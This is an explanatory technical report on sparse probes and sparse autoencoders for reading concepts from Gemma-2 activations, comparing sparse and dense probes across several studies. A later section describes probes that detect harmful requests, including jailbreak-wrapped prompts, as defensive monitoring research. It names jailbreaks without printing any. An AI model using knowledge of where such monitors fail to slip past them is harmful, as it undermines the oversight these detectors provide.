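# Sparsity Priors in Probing and the Random-Feature Baseline

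## What is a probe, and what is its score meant to show?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether those activations carry some property of the input, such as the language of a text, the tense of a verb, or the profession of the person described. The probe learns from labelled examples while the network stays fixed, and researchers treat the probe's score on examples outside the training set as evidence about what the network represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, counts probes among the most widely used tools in the field.

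Many researchers restrict their probes to a few features, often one or five, because they expect a concept that the model represents to show up in only a few. This expectation is called a sparsity prior. A good score is weaker evidence for the prior if the same probe also scores well with randomly drawn features. The score with random features is called the random-feature baseline.

### The running example

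An example task is to decide whether the subject of a short online biography is a nurse. The biographies come from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which used them to study gender bias in software that guesses people's occupations. The dataset holds over 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations, according to *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024). *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) later turned it into yes-or-no tasks, one occupation against the rest, with 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts per task. Every text was cut to 128 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

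The model is Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google DeepMind. It passes the text through 26 layers, and after each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector and written $x$ from here on. This vector has 2,304 entries (Gemma Team, 2024, *Gemma 2*). The example uses layer 12, near the middle of the model, and reads the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Averaging the vectors over all tokens gives one vector per biography. The task is to decide from that vector whether the biography is about a nurse.

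### Features as directions, and superposition

The 2,304 numbers need not mean anything individually. Researchers usually suppose that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a vector $d$ of length 1 such that the projection $d \cdot x = \sum_i d_i x_i$ is large when the concept is present and close to zero when it is absent. In this report, a feature is a direction together with the value of the projection onto it. This definition is deliberately loose. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that also influence the model's behaviour, a much stronger condition that a probe cannot check.

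If concepts are directions, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of them:

$$x \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength on this input. A space of 2,304 dimensions can have at most 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model could presumably use far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores these concepts as $m$ directions, where $m$ is much larger than the number of dimensions. The directions then overlap slightly, so reading one feature picks up some interference from the others.

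A toy case in two dimensions shows how this can work. Three features can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. When only one is active at strength 1, projecting the activation onto that feature's direction gives 1 and projecting it onto either of the others gives −0.5, so a threshold at zero identifies the active feature. When all three are active at strength 1, the vectors cancel to zero and the activation no longer shows which features are present. Extra features can therefore be packed in without much loss only if few of them are active at once.

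In the toy case, the first coordinate is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for the other two, so it reacts to all three. Neurons, the individual units inside a layer, behave similarly. Each neuron is one axis of a space where many feature directions lie at an angle to the axes, so it responds to several unrelated concepts. Such neurons are called polysemantic. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found many of them in the early layers of language models, each firing on a large collection of unrelated word sequences. They also point out that there is even less reason to look at single coordinates in the residual stream, since no operation in the model singles out those axes.

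Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and that some representations are not linear directions. The hypothesis probably holds for many concepts but not all.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the model's features are directions that nobody has labelled, one way to look for them is to learn a large dictionary of directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this. It consists of an encoder and a decoder, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write as

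$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The running example uses a dictionary of 16,384 entries ($2^{14}$), one of the sizes that Lieberum and colleagues trained for every layer of Gemma-2-2B. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has 16,384 rows of 2,304 numbers. Each row projects the activation onto one direction, the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the result, and the function $\sigma$ sets it to zero unless it is large enough. This gives 16,384 values, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each value by its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activation. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while limiting how many values are nonzero, through either a penalty or a hard cap. Training uses no labels, so nothing in it refers to nurses.

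A latent is one unit of the dictionary, together with the value it takes on an input. Lieberum and colleagues chose the word to distinguish the directions an SAE learns from the features the model is thought to have. Much of the dispute is about whether these directions match those features.

L0 is the average number of latents that are active, meaning non-zero, on one token. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) lists an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 38, so a typical token activates about 0.23 percent of the dictionary. Only about half of the latents fired at all on the evaluation text. A biography of 128 tokens could activate up to 128 × 38 = 4,864 different latents, though the real number will be lower because the same ones recur. Averaging over a whole text can therefore give a fairly large number of non-zero values, even though few latents are active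 on each token.

### Dense and k-sparse probes

The probes in question are nearly all linear, and for yes-or-no labels that means logistic regression. The probe multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products and a bias, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

If $p$ is above 0.5, the answer is "nurse". A dense probe may put weight on every coordinate of the activation, so in the example it has 2,304 weights and a bias. Gurnee and colleagues define a k-sparse probe as a linear classifier with at most $k$ non-zero coefficients. It can run on neurons, SAE latents or any other set of features. The number $k$ is unrelated to L0, which is the number of latents active on a token.

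To build a k-sparse probe, Karvonen and colleagues run every token of a biography through the SAE, average each latent over the tokens, and pick the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between the nurses' biographies and the others. Then they fit a logistic regression on those latents alone. They report results for $k$ of 1, 2 and 5 and concentrate on 1. With $k = 1$, the probe has a single weight and a bias, so it can only set a threshold on one latent.

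In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran this benchmark on an SAE with about 65,000 latents at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy was 0.722 with one latent and 0.852 with five.

### Scores and their chance levels

Accuracy is the share of test texts that the probe labels correctly. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe gives a higher output to a randomly picked nurse's biography than to a randomly picked biography of someone who isn't a nurse, with ties counting half. AUC depends only on how the probe orders the texts. A probe with one latent and a positive weight orders them by the latent's value, so the fitting step has no effect on the AUC.

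Cross-entropy takes the probabilities themselves into account. With $y = 1$ for a nurse and $y = 0$ for anyone else, it is the average over the $N$ test texts of the penalty for putting too little probability on the right answer:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\,y_n \ln p_n + (1-y_n)\ln(1-p_n)\,\right]$$

A lower score is better. A probe that has no information about the label and gives every text a probability of 0.5 scores $-\ln 0.5 = \ln 2$, about 0.693, on each text. A probe can do worse than that by being confident and wrong. If it gives "nurse" a probability of 0.99 for a biography of a lawyer, it scores about 4.6 on that text.

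The chance level of a score is what the best constant guess achieves, and for two of the three scores it depends on the mix of labels:

| Score | Constant guess, half the texts about nurses | Constant guess, one fifth about nurses | Perfect probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0 |

The column for one fifth matters in practice because Karvonen and colleagues require only that at least 20 percent of the texts in a task be positive. An accuracy of 0.8 is respectable on balanced labels, but when four texts in five are negative, a probe can reach it by always predicting negative. In the running example, half of the biographies are about nurses, so the chance levels are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.693. These levels vary slightly by luck, and on 1,000 test texts, guessing usually gives an accuracy between about 0.47 and 0.53.

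### Three claims that a high score is used to support

Suppose a probe with a single latent labels 85 percent of the test biographies correctly. Researchers use such scores to support three claims: that the information is present in the activation, that it is encoded in only a few features, and that those features are the model's own units. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs different evidence.

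Presence is the easiest to establish. An accuracy of 0.85 on unseen texts is far above 0.5, so something in the activation separates the nurses' biographies from the others, though the score doesn't identify what. A dense probe would have been enough to show this. First names and pronouns reveal gender, which is why De-Arteaga and colleagues compared classifiers with and without them. If nine in ten nurses in the data were women and half of everyone else, a probe that picked up only gender would already reach 0.70. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues note that if the contrast texts are random tokens, a probe for "is a politician" cannot be told apart from a probe for "is a person". A good score therefore shows only that the activation carries information that separates these two sets of texts. As Barez and colleagues stress, it does not show that later layers use that information.

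Arguing that the information sits in few features requires a k-sparse probe. Karvonen and colleagues reason that if the chosen latents align well with the concept, the accuracy will be high. Chanin describes how people read the result in the other direction, taking higher accuracy at small $k$ to mean that concepts align with small numbers of latents. This converse follows only if latents that do not align with the concept would score low.

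The claim also depends on the dictionary. If we add the weight vector of a good dense probe for nurses to the SAE as latent number 16,385, with no threshold, a probe on that one latent scores as well as the dense probe did. Any property that a dense probe can find is captured by a single feature in some dictionary, so "few features" is informative only when the dictionary was built without the labels, as an SAE's is.

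The most ambitious claim is that the latents a probe selects are units in which the model itself computes. Gurnee and colleagues lean towards this when they argue that a sparse probe gives a more reliable signal that the model explicitly represents a feature and uses it downstream, because the probe has too little capacity to memorise correlations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe a similar claim as a basic premise of SAEs, that the learned directions line up with the model's true features. They report that earlier work took good scores on sparse probing, among other measures, as evidence for it. Nobody can check this directly because, as Chanin notes, the true features of a language model are unknown. More direct evidence would come from changing a latent's value and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes with it, which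 probing does not do.

Going from a high score to "few features", and from there to "the model's own units", assumes that features with no special standing would score clearly worse. Anyone with the activations can test this by drawing 16,384 directions at random, setting thresholds so that about 38 of them are active on a typical token, choosing the best one or five by the same rule as before, and training the same probe to tell nurses' biographies from the rest of the same 4,000. Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test on SAEs whose encoder or decoder directions stayed at or near random values. These SAEs scored only slightly below fully trained ones on sparse probing.

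## Why put a sparsity prior on a probe, and does it help?

### From a prior to a penalty

In Bayesian statistics, a sparsity prior takes the form of a probability distribution $p(w)$ over the probe's weights, which the researcher chooses before seeing any labels. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the likelihood, the probability of the training labels given the weights, and the most probable weights are those that maximise

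$$\ln p(\text{labels} \mid w) + \ln p(w)$$

The likelihood term is the negative cross-entropy, summed over the training texts instead of averaged. The term $\ln p(w)$ lowers the total for weights that seemed implausible beforehand, so it acts as a penalty.

A common choice is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Each weight has density $\frac{\lambda}{2} e^{-\lambda |w_j|}$, and taking logarithms gives

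$$\ln p(w) = -\lambda \sum_j |w_j| + \text{constant}$$

This is the L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ to the loss for every unit of absolute weight. A Gaussian prior likewise gives the L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights and is the usual choice for dense probes.

L1 sets many weights to exactly zero, while L2 does not. Moving a weight from 0 to 0.01 adds $0.01\lambda$ to the loss under L1, so the weight stays at zero unless the fitting error falls faster than the penalty grows. Under L2 with the same coefficient, the move adds only $0.0001\lambda$, so almost any small improvement in fit outweighs the penalty.

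A weight drawn from a Laplace distribution is almost never exactly zero. Zeros appear in a fitted probe only because the researcher takes the single most probable set of weights, and averaging over all plausible sets would remove them. So the Laplace prior assumes that most weights are small and a few are large, which is weaker than assuming that most features are irrelevant. It also shrinks the useful weights towards zero along with the useless ones. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) criticizes L1 penalties on an SAE's latents for the same reason, and calls L1 an imperfect approximation to counting the non-zero values.

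A spike-and-slab prior expresses irrelevance directly. Each weight is exactly zero with probability $1-\pi$ (the spike) and otherwise comes from a wide distribution (the slab). If we treat "zero or not" as a separate choice for each weight, and the slab is practically flat over the plausible range, the prior depends only on the number $k$ of non-zero weights:

$$\ln p(w) = -k \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \text{constant}$$

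Statisticians also call this count L0, but it is different from an SAE's L0. If a researcher expects about 5 of the 16,384 latents in the running example to matter, then $\pi = 5/16{,}384$ and each additional latent adds a penalty of about 8.1. With 4,000 training biographies, a latent is worth including if it lowers the average cross-entropy by more than about 0.002.

That requirement is easy to meet. A probe with a fixed limit of five latents is much stricter, because it cannot add a sixth, however much that would improve the fit. The limit corresponds to a prior that gives zero probability to any larger set, which no amount of data can overturn. There are about $10^{19}$ ways to choose five latents from 16,384, so finding the best set is hard, and researchers mostly use shortcuts.

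### The statistical argument

If the assumption is true, it can save a great deal of training data. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, studied logistic regression with $D$ inputs of which only $r$ are needed. Suppose that some probe using only those $r$ inputs, with weights of limited size, predicts well. Ng proved that L1 logistic regression comes close to that probe's cross-entropy, with high probability, once the number of training examples reaches

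$$n \propto \log D \times \text{a polynomial in } r \text{ and the other quantities}$$

The other quantities are the limits on the weights, the required accuracy and the allowed chance of failure. The number of irrelevant inputs enters only through the logarithm.

L2 logistic regression has no such guarantee because it is rotation-invariant, meaning that its predictions stay the same if we rotate all the training and test inputs in the same way. For any rotation $M$, $w \cdot x = (Mw) \cdot (Mx)$, so the rotated weights fit the rotated inputs exactly as well as the original weights fit the original inputs. Rotation doesn't change the length of $w$, or therefore the L2 penalty, so the best weights rotate with the data. The same is true of unregularised logistic regression, most support vector machines (classifiers that look for the widest gap between two classes), and neural networks with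 the usual kind of random starting weights.

A rotation-invariant learner cannot favour the original axes, so learning a label that depends on one axis is as hard for it as learning one that could depend on any direction. Ng proved that for any such learner there is a problem where the label depends only on whether $x_1$ exceeds a threshold, yet the learner needs at least on the order of $D/\varepsilon$ examples to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$. A good feature-selection method would need a number proportional to $\log D$.

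In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and a single relevant input, L1 logistic regression kept a very low error as the number of inputs rose to 1,000, while the error with L2 quickly approached 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. L1 also had lower error than L2 when three inputs were relevant, and when all inputs carried some information but their relevance fell exponentially from one input to the next.

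So in the running example, a large dictionary adds little to the number of training examples an L1 probe needs. Going from 2,304 activation coordinates to 16,384 latents multiplies the number of inputs by seven but raises its logarithm by only a quarter. L1 is only guaranteed to come close to the best sparse probe, so if every sparse probe is poor, the L1 probe may be poor too. The negative result for L2 describes a worst case, and Ng points out that support vector machines can work well even with infinitely many inputs if the gap between the classes is wide relative to the spread of the data. A dense probe may therefore learn a concept from few examples if the model separates it clearly enough.

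### Localising a concept and limiting the probe

Researchers who study the inner workings of models also want sparse probes because they narrow down what to examine. A dense probe for nurses has 2,304 weights and gives little idea of where to look next, whereas a probe on one neuron or latent gives researchers a single unit to inspect on other texts and switch off. Gurnee and colleagues did this with neurons that fire on French text. In Pythia-70M, a small open model with about 12,000 neurons, setting one such neuron to zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8 percent on average and left other text almost unaffected. In a model of the same family with 6.9 billion parameters, switching off one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent. Switching off neurons that their probes had selected for people's gender or occupation left the model about as good at classifying people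 by these properties. A sparse probe can therefore find candidates for such experiments quickly, but many of them may not matter much.

Sparsity also leaves the probe less room to compute the concept by itself. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a model that represents whether a shape is red and whether it is a triangle, each as a direction. Suppose each projection is 1 when the property is present and 0 otherwise. The sum

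$$\text{red} + \text{triangle} - 1.5$$

is then positive only for red triangles. A linear probe can learn this sum, score perfectly, and appear to have found a "red triangle" feature, although the probe itself combined the two properties. In the extreme case, they suggest, the "probe" could be a model as large as GPT-3 trained on nothing but the vectors that stand for the input tokens. It would find almost any property, represented or not.

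A probe limited to one feature cannot form this sum. Suppose half of the shapes are red triangles and the rest are divided equally among red squares, blue triangles and blue squares. A threshold on "red" alone misclassifies the red squares, a sixth of the shapes, so its accuracy is 0.83. That would still look like a respectable score, even though "red triangle" has no direction of its own in this model. A probe with two features can form the sum, so a limit of five leaves quite a lot of room for combining features.

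### Sparsity depends on the coordinates

Whether a set of weights is sparse depends on the choice of axes. A concept that lies along the first of two axes has weights $(1, 0)$. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the weights become $(0.71, 0.71)$. They still describe the same direction with the same length, so the L2 penalty is unchanged. But both weights are now non-zero, and the L1 penalty is 41 percent higher.

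In 2,304 dimensions the effect is much larger. A random rotation spreads a single weight of 1 over all the coordinates, and the new weights are typically about $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48$, or 0.02, in size. The L1 penalty rises about 38-fold, and even the largest new weight is usually below 0.1.

Suppose the averages of the two classes are 4 units apart along the original axis, and every direction has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold on the original coordinate labels 98 percent of the inputs correctly. After the rotation, the best single coordinate gets about 56 percent right, while an L2 dense probe makes the same predictions as before. In real activations the noise is far from equal in all directions, so a rotation may reduce accuracy less there. But L1 needs fewer examples because it favors probes that use few coordinates, so Ng's advantage depends on a few coordinates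 being enough to separate the classes.

There is some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on tasks that ask whether a token completes a compound word such as "social security". They multiplied the neuron activations by a random square matrix, trained one-feature probes on the resulting coordinates, and compared the 50 best coordinates with the 50 best neurons, averaging over five random matrices. The neurons were more predictive. Gurnee and colleagues think the test probably understates the difference, because the tasks were easy and other clues in the context helped the random coordinates.

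The residual stream has no such operation, so an SAE has to supply the axes. A sparse probe on SAE latents therefore assumes both that a few features would suffice in the right dictionary and that this SAE is close enough to that dictionary. If the probe does badly, either assumption may be false.

Gao and colleagues used single-latent probes to measure the quality of SAEs. They collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying the sentiment or the language of a text, trained a logistic regression on each latent, and recorded the lowest cross-entropy that any latent reached on each task. SAEs trained on GPT-2 small and GPT-4 did better than single coordinates of the residual stream, and the GPT-4 SAEs improved during training although their training used no labels. This is some evidence that SAEs find better axes than the residual stream's arbitrary coordinates. But Gao and colleagues also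 warn that the metric "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". An SAE scores well if it has a latent that matches a category the researchers thought of, and the model may use different categories.

### Concepts that are split or spread out

The model may, for example, have several narrower features where the researcher has one category. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with words in capital letters. A small model might use one neuron for all of them, while a larger one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. A single-neuron probe for "all capitals" would then do worse on the larger model, even though that model makes finer distinctions.

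The same could happen with nurses. Suppose an SAE has five latents for five kinds of nurse, each kind makes up a fifth of the nurses' biographies, and no latent ever fires on anyone else. A probe with one latent finds a fifth of the nurses, so its accuracy on balanced labels is 0.60. A probe with all five has an accuracy of 1. If the SAE instead had twenty such latents for twenty equally common kinds, a probe with five would reach only about 0.63. In both SAEs, the full set of latents identifies every nurse, and the scores differ only because of how finely the dictionary divides the concept and how many latents the probe can use.

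A concept can also be a combination of broader ones. Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons for a person's sex, for whether the person is alive, and for sports. A probe for "living female soccer player" would then need three neurons. From the scores alone, this is hard to distinguish from superposition, where several polysemantic neurons jointly encode one concept. In both cases, a one-feature probe does badly and a probe with a few more features does well.

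Some properties do not seem to be sparse. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a "falsehood" neuron on a dataset of true and false factual statements. Their sparse probes did badly, and accuracy kept rising until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90 percent on the best layer. They suspect that the probe picked up a diffuse pattern of confusion at an unexpected word and that there was no falsehood feature. If so, the sparse probes' failure was informative, but a low score alone doesn't distinguish this case from one where the SAE has split the concept into many latents or missed it.

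### Sparse SAE probes on 113 datasets

If the two assumptions behind SAE probes hold well enough, these probes should beat dense ones at least where training data are scarce or misleading. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks of varied difficulty, from recognising basketball players by name to deciding whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They ran their main experiments on Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of the model in the running example, and repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B. Both models had publicly available SAEs.

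Their SAE probes read the last token of each text. From an SAE with about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents, they picked 16 or 128 by the difference between classes, as in the running example, then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. This prior is much looser than a limit of one or five latents. They chose it after a preliminary comparison with 1,024 training examples, in which probes got better as $k$ increased, and better again on SAEs with a higher L0.

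The competing methods used the activations directly. One was logistic regression with an L2 penalty, the standard dense probe. The others were logistic regression on the activations' main directions of variation, nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of similar training texts), XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the five baseline methods, using a procedure they call a "quiver of arrows". For each task, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE probes added. Choosing on validation data avoids the common error of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that did best on the test data, where some will look good by luck.

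With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly when SAE probes were available. Kantamneni and colleagues did not find this surprising, since an SAE loses some of the information in the activation and a sparsity prior adds little when data are plentiful. They expected more from four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they varied | Result |
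|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | No meaningful gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | 0 to 50 percent of the training labels flipped | No meaningful advantage over L2 logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Test texts altered, for example translated, on 8 tasks | SAE probes often worse than logistic regression |

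Under label noise and covariate shift, validation data are a poor guide to the test data, so the study compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In the other two conditions, the selection procedure chose SAE probes on as many as 40 tasks, but there was no gain on average.

The result for scarce data is the hardest to reconcile with the statistical argument. The activations have several thousand coordinates, so with 1,024 examples or fewer a dense probe has more inputs than examples, which is the setting where Ng's L2 probes failed. The model probably separates many of these properties clearly, along directions in which the activations vary a lot, so a dense probe can find them from few examples. Ng allows for this in a remark about wide gaps between classes. Alternatively, the properties may be sparse in some dictionary other than the ones these SAEs learned.

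One failure under covariate shift shows how an SAE latent can be too narrow. The task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the best latent had an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then checked the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. They had also suspected that irrelevant latents caused the poor results, so they used another language model to rank the latents by relevance and kept only the best. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on a question-answering task, far less than the shift had lowered it.

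### How much came from reading every token

An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic was more favourable to SAE probes, finding them slightly better than dense probes on one dataset. The SAE probes took the maximum of each latent over all tokens in the text, and the baseline did the same with each activation coordinate.

That baseline is weaker than it looks. A latent's maximum shows whether the latent fired strongly anywhere in the text. The maximum of a residual-stream coordinate has no comparable meaning, because the coordinate isn't a natural unit in the first place, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that it works poorly. They built a better baseline with attention pooling. This probe has two learned vectors, $q$ and $v$, and its output for a text with activations $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is

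$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_{s} e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

The vector $q$ sets each token's weight, and $v$ reads the property from the tokens with the most weight. Both use projections onto learned directions, so the probe does not depend on the coordinate axes.

When all the probes read only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of the datasets. Letting the SAE probes take maxima over all tokens raised this to 19.6 percent, on 60 randomly selected datasets with 128 latents per probe. The figure dropped to 8.7 percent once the baselines could also use attention pooling, so most of the apparent advantage had come from comparing a probe that read the whole text with one that read a single token. Since 8.7 percent is still higher than 2.2 percent, taking maxima over latents may be useful on some tasks, but this isn't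 a general case for sparsity.

Kantamneni and colleagues mention another favourable study, by Gallifant and colleagues, in which SAE probes beat dense probes on safety-related datasets. But the SAE probes used all the latents, with no limit on $k$, and the baselines used only a single token.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion on a more practical task, detecting when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful. They had hoped that a probe with few SAE latents would rely on the main concept rather than accidental patterns in the training data, and so work better on new kinds of prompt.

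They used the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, with 4,046 training prompts. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, and the harmless ones were ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts, using wordings meant to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. They tested whether a probe still worked on unfamiliar material with a further 3,850 prompts from other sources, which used different jailbreaks and different harmless rewordings.

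A dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes with a single SAE latent could not fit even the training prompts. With about 20 latents, the probes separated the familiar prompts almost perfectly but did noticeably worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

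Part of that gap comes from information the SAE discards, not from the limit on how many latents the probe can use. Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the activation itself. This lowered AUC by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 after the further training. The lost information mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts, and a sparse probe on the SAE's latents could not recover it.

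Their other explanations concern the prior itself. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. It may depend partly on the judgement of whoever wrote the labels, but then it would be surprising that the dense probe generalised so well. The SAE may also have learned the relevant concepts imperfectly.

An accidental regularity in the data may also have its own latent, a possibility that undermines the original argument more directly. In an early version of one study's data, only the harmless prompts contained questions, and a latent for question marks was among the best at separating the two classes. A probe limited to one latent could easily have chosen it. Limiting a probe to few features favours whatever the dictionary can represent with few latents, and punctuation is easier to represent that way than harmful intent.

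### Two replies on behalf of SAE probes

Both studies probed layer 20 for all their main comparisons, which may have put the sparse probes at a disadvantage. A model might represent one concept in a few features at layer 12 and another at layer 25. Unlike a sparse probe, a dense probe on the wrong layer can still combine many weakly related features into a good prediction. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there. A fairer comparison would use validation data to select the layer for each method. This might narrow the gap somewhat but seems unlikely to reverse results that hold across 113 tasks and several conditions. Better SAEs are a less promising remedy so far. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found only a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant.

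A stronger reply is that SAE latents help show what a probe relies on. Researchers can read the texts on which a latent fires and notice a problem that would be hard to see in a list of several thousand weights. Smith and colleagues found the imbalance in question marks this way, and were not sure they would have noticed it with dense probes alone. They then corrected the data for all probes, so the SAE probably improved the score of the dense probe that beat it.

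Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. On the task of identifying whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text, a latent that fires mainly on punctuation had an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. But they also found this flaw in the dataset with a dense probe, by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Latents were more convenient, partly because public websites already describe many of them. They can also expose several flaws separately, whereas a dense probe would mix them together.

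The best evidence for the prior in either study comes from CoLA, a dataset of English sentences that people labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found one latent, in an SAE with about a million, that fired on ungrammatical sentences. It also fired on some sentences labelled grammatical, but the researchers thought many of these looked ungrammatical too. They had three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority label differed from the original on 25 percent of them. Measured against the majority labels, the single latent, a 128-latent probe and a dense probe were about equally accurate across all 1,000 sentences. On the 25 percent where the labels differed, the single latent did best, followed by the 128-latent probe, and the dense probe did considerably worse.

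We would expect this result if the more flexible probes had learned some of the labelling errors, since a threshold on one latent can hardly fit individual mistakes. The evidence would be stronger if the judges had been linguists, because language models may share blind spots with the latents of another language model. The result also comes from a single dataset with an unusually helpful latent, and the experiments with deliberately flipped labels found no such benefit on average.

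## How is a sparse probe trained, and how does choosing features raise its score?

Training a sparse probe means using the labels to select its features and set their weights. Selecting one latent out of 16,384 this way can raise the training score even if none of the latents has anything to do with nurses. Fitting one weight and a bias to the same 4,000 biographies can then add only a little overfitting.

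### From tokens to a held-out score

For the nurse task, the SAE computes 16,384 latent values for each token in the 4,000 training biographies, which have up to 128 tokens each. The researcher averages these values over the tokens in each biography to get one row per biography, then uses the labels to pick $k$ latents and fit a logistic regression on them. The researcher then applies the same latents and weights to the 1,000 test biographies.

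The averaging, known as pooling, loses information. A latent that fires at strength 6 on two tokens out of 128 has an average of 0.09, about the same as one that stays at 0.1 throughout. Taking the maximum would separate the two but ignore how often a latent fires. Gurnee and colleagues point out that pooling also makes a good score harder to interpret. A neuron that fires only on French nouns and one that fires only on French verbs both have high averages on French text, so either could be mistaken for a general "French" neuron.

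### Ranking features one at a time

Researchers have several rules for picking the latents. The simplest, and the one in Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark, takes the absolute difference between the class means of each latent $z_j$:

$$s_j = \left|\,\bar z_j^{\,\text{nurse}} - \bar z_j^{\,\text{other}}\right|$$

This is very fast, but it doesn't account for how much the latent varies within each class. Suppose the class means of one latent differ by 0.2, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and those of another differ by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The rule ranks the first latent higher. If the values are normally distributed, the best threshold on that latent classifies 54 percent of the texts correctly, compared with 84 percent for the second. The F-statistic, which divides the variation between classes by the variation within them, would rank the second higher.

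Mutual information measures how much knowing the latent's value reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(z_j; y) = H(y) - H(y \mid z_j)$$

With balanced classes, $H(y)$ is $\ln 2$, the cross-entropy of a constant guess, and $H(y \mid z_j)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier could reach from this latent alone. Because that classifier may have any shape, mutual information can be high for a latent that logistic regression can't use. If a latent is always 5 for nurses and either 0 or 10, equally often, for everyone else, its mutual information is the full $\ln 2$, but the best logistic regression on it has a weight of zero and does no better than guessing. Mutual information is also harder to compute, because researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of continuous values. Gurnee and colleagues use a method based on nearest neighbours.

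All these rules score each latent separately, so if two latents fire on the same texts, both get high scores even though the second adds nothing to the first. An L1-penalised logistic regression on all the candidates avoids some of this duplication because it tends to give weight to only some of the latents in a similar group. The researcher then keeps the $k$ latents with the largest absolute weights.

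Gurnee and colleagues compared these rules on over 100 tasks and seven Pythia models, using the F1 score on held-out data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of positives that the probe finds). It has no fixed chance level. A probe that calls every example positive scores 0.33 if a fifth of the examples are positive and 0.67 if half are.

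| How the neurons were chosen | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=8$ | Seconds |
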